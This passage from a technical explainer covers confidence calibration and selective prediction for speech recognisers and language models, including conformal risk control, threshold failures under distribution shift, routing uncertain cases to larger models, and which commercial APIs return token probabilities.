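| Audiobooks | Module trained on audiobooks | 0.30% | 4.50% | 0.923 |
| Common Voice | Token softmax | 15.99% | 34.77% | 0.853 |
| Common Voice | Module trained on audiobooks | 9.54% | 19.59% | 0.866 |
| Common Voice | Module trained on Common Voice | 2.26% | 6.67% | 0.872 |

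On audiobooks, the recogniser got about 95% of words right, so the average calibration error was small from the start. The less common bins had larger errors, which the MCE shows. Two modules that had more than 100 times as many parameters, and also took the recogniser's internal states as input, had MCEs of 21.22% and 12.06%.

The AUROC barely changed, so the module mainly made the scores more accurate and did little to improve their ranking. For whole words, the MCE fell from 17.91% to 8.17%, but the ranking got worse, with the AUROC falling from 0.931 to 0.899. An engineer who only needs to rank words and tune a threshold would have done better with the original scores.

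The recogniser had been trained on audiobooks, and its word error rate rose from 4.6% to 45.8% on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The audiobook-trained module still beat the token softmax, but its MCE of 19.59% was far too high to take its confidences literally. Training a new module on 20,000 Common Voice recordings, without changing the recogniser, reduced the MCE to 6.67%. New modules also worked for Dutch, with a Dutch recogniser (4.41%), and for noisy dinner-party conversation, with the original recogniser fine-tuned on conversations (7.51%).

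The module uses only the winning transcript, so it can't detect a close rival in the candidate list. It also can't flag words that the recogniser left out, since they have no tokens to score.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new input below a set limit, for any model and confidence score. It requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two wouldn't change the probability of the data. This holds for cases drawn at random from the same stream of inputs, but it may not hold if the calibration cases are last year's calls and the new cases are this year's.

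The standard guarantee also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. The number of wrong answers per 100 inputs meets this condition, but the error rate among accepted answers does not. In the ten-case example, that rate rose from 17% to 33% when the threshold went from 0.75 to 0.92. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that the guarantee can fail for such losses. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that the error rate among accepted outputs is harder to control because the number accepted also varies by chance.

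Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, avoid the ratio by rewriting the loss. If α is the highest acceptable error rate, the loss is 1 − α for a wrong accepted answer, −α for a right accepted answer and 0 for a rejected answer. The average loss is zero or less exactly when the error rate among accepted answers is at most α. In the ten-case example with α = 0.2, a threshold of 0.75 accepts one wrong and five right transcripts, so the average loss is (0.8 − 5 × 0.2) / 10 = −0.02.

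Lin and Dong then add a safety margin of (1 − α) / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With ten cases the margin is 0.07, which raises the total above zero, so the threshold fails. They also require every stricter threshold to pass, which rules out thresholds that look good by luck. (The strictest one must still accept some answers, because a threshold that accepts nothing has a cost of zero and would fail too.)

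With the error limit set at 15%, the method answered 46.2% of conversational questions, with an average error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% of medical multiple-choice questions, with an average error rate of 13.8%. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. Because the averages were so close to 15%, some individual runs probably exceeded the limit.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) offers guarantees that hold for finite samples but also depend on exchangeability. The method gives each new case an e-value, a non-negative number constructed so that its product with the unknown loss averages at most one. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the loss is small, and a statistical test uses the e-values to decide which outputs to trust.

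Salem and colleagues try 100 thresholds on the top share and keep the most permissive one whose Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is at most 10%. This should keep the true error rate at or below 10% in at least 95% of calibrations. They tested this on 500 random splits of the science questions into calibration and test halves. Across three models, the error rate on the test half exceeded 10% in 9–11% of the splits, about twice as often as intended.

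The researchers blame the small calibration sets, but a valid bound should hold at any sample size. Searching through 100 thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Testing a single threshold chosen in advance would remove this added risk. The test halves are also small, so the measured error rate can exceed 10% even when the true rate is below 10%.

### When the mix of inputs changes

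A guarantee on the overall error rate doesn't hold for every group of inputs. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced these figures to 0%, 0% and 11%.

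They had defined difficulty by the same top share that the threshold used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined difficulty by a different model's confidence instead, a single threshold still failed in 31–39% of trials, while separate thresholds failed in 2–7%.

Each separate threshold has its own chance of failing, so Salem and colleagues divide the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of groups, which should make all the limits hold at the same time. Their full method first applies the threshold for a question's difficulty level. If that leaves the question unanswered, the method applies a general threshold, which they calibrate only on questions that the specific thresholds left unanswered. The table shows the results on the original mix of questions.

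| Model | Answered, one threshold | Answered, full method | Trials over 10%, one threshold | Trials over 10%, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The method reduced Qwen's error rate to 1.8%, far below the 10% limit, so it withheld many answers that it could safely have given. All 500 trials reused the same 1,172 questions, so zero failures is weaker evidence than it would be with 500 fresh sets of questions.

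Changing the prompt can also break a guarantee. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate among its answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating the threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

Random label errors had a milder effect. Flipping 5% of the calibration labels made the procedure more cautious, reducing the proportion of questions answered from 84.9% to 56.6%. Most answers were right, so most flips marked a right answer as wrong. A labelling program that tends to accept wrong answers would instead make the threshold too lenient.

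### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

When a system's confidence is low, it can pass the case to a larger, more expensive model instead of withholding an answer. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this on 2,100 decisions about whether school students had shown that they understood a mathematical idea. Three experts had judged each case. A small model gave a judgement and a stated confidence, from 0 to 100, that it was correct. If the confidence fell below a threshold, the larger model's judgement replaced the small model's.

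Here the model writes its confidence as a number, and a threshold on that number works the same way as a threshold on the top share. The table gives agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Small model → large model | AUROC of confidence | Passed on | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, routed | Kappa, large alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
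| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The small model handles every case, so the cost per case is the small model's price plus the large model's price times the fraction of cases passed on to it. For Claude, 1,000 decisions cost $1.64 + 0.066 × $9.49, or about $2.27, instead of $9.49 with the large model alone. GPT-5.4 nano's confidence scores were too low, so almost half of the cases went to the larger model, which used up much of the saving.

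Gemini Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values in 2,100 decisions, nearly all of them close to 100. No threshold could bring its routed results within 0.02 of the large model's kappa, which was Burleigh's standard for success. An engineer who wanted more accuracy than the strictest threshold gave would have had to send every decision to the large model.

The figures support a weaker version of Burleigh's conclusion that the quality of the confidence signal decides whether routing works. Even with Gemini's poor signal, passing 13% of cases to the large model closed about 60% of the gap between the two models, far more than a random 13% would have closed. Claude's routing closed only about half of the gap between Haiku and Opus, but it met the standard more easily because that gap was small to begin with.

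The stronger model may also do poorly on the cases it receives. On those that Haiku passed to it, Opus reached a kappa of only 0.471, compared with 0.211 for Haiku.

### When the interface gives no token probabilities

An engineer needs token probabilities to calculate a top share, and many of the leading commercial models don't provide them. Anthropic's interface doesn't return them, according to Burleigh. Google introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). It has intentionally dropped them from Gemini 3 models, according to a reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on Google's developer forum. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them when J_Kvt tried it.

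Whether OpenAI's interface returns token probabilities depends on the model and the settings. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026), developers got them from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, although requests for several alternatives per token sometimes caused server errors. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list instead of probabilities whenever the answer had to follow a fixed JSON format.

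According to OpenAI's model guide, users can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. EvoLink, a reseller, says Astra rejects requests for token probabilities. Users can switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but these models may still not return probabilities, so an engineer should send a test request before designing a system that relies on them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read its probabilities directly.

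The substitute that takes the least compute is to ask the model for its confidence, as Burleigh did, because this adds no extra calls. However, the quality of the stated confidence varies greatly between models and tasks. In tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues, a small Llama model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on grade-school mathematics, while 65% of its answers were right, and the AUROC was only 0.548.

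Asking the model each question five times and combining its stated confidences raised the AUROC to 0.736, using five times the compute. The combined score is the sum of the confidences for the answers that matched the majority, divided by the sum for all five. If three answers are "12", with confidences of 90, 80 and 95, and two are "15", with 70 and 60, the score is 265 / 395, or 0.67.

Engineers can also ignore stated confidence and measure how similar the sampled answers are. On trivia questions, this similarity measure had an AUROC of 0.793 with five samples, compared with 0.841 for sequence probability.

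An open-weight model could also score the commercial model's candidates. The top share would then reflect the open-weight model's uncertainty, which may be largely unrelated to the commercial model's mistakes, as Wu and Xiao found with redefined words.
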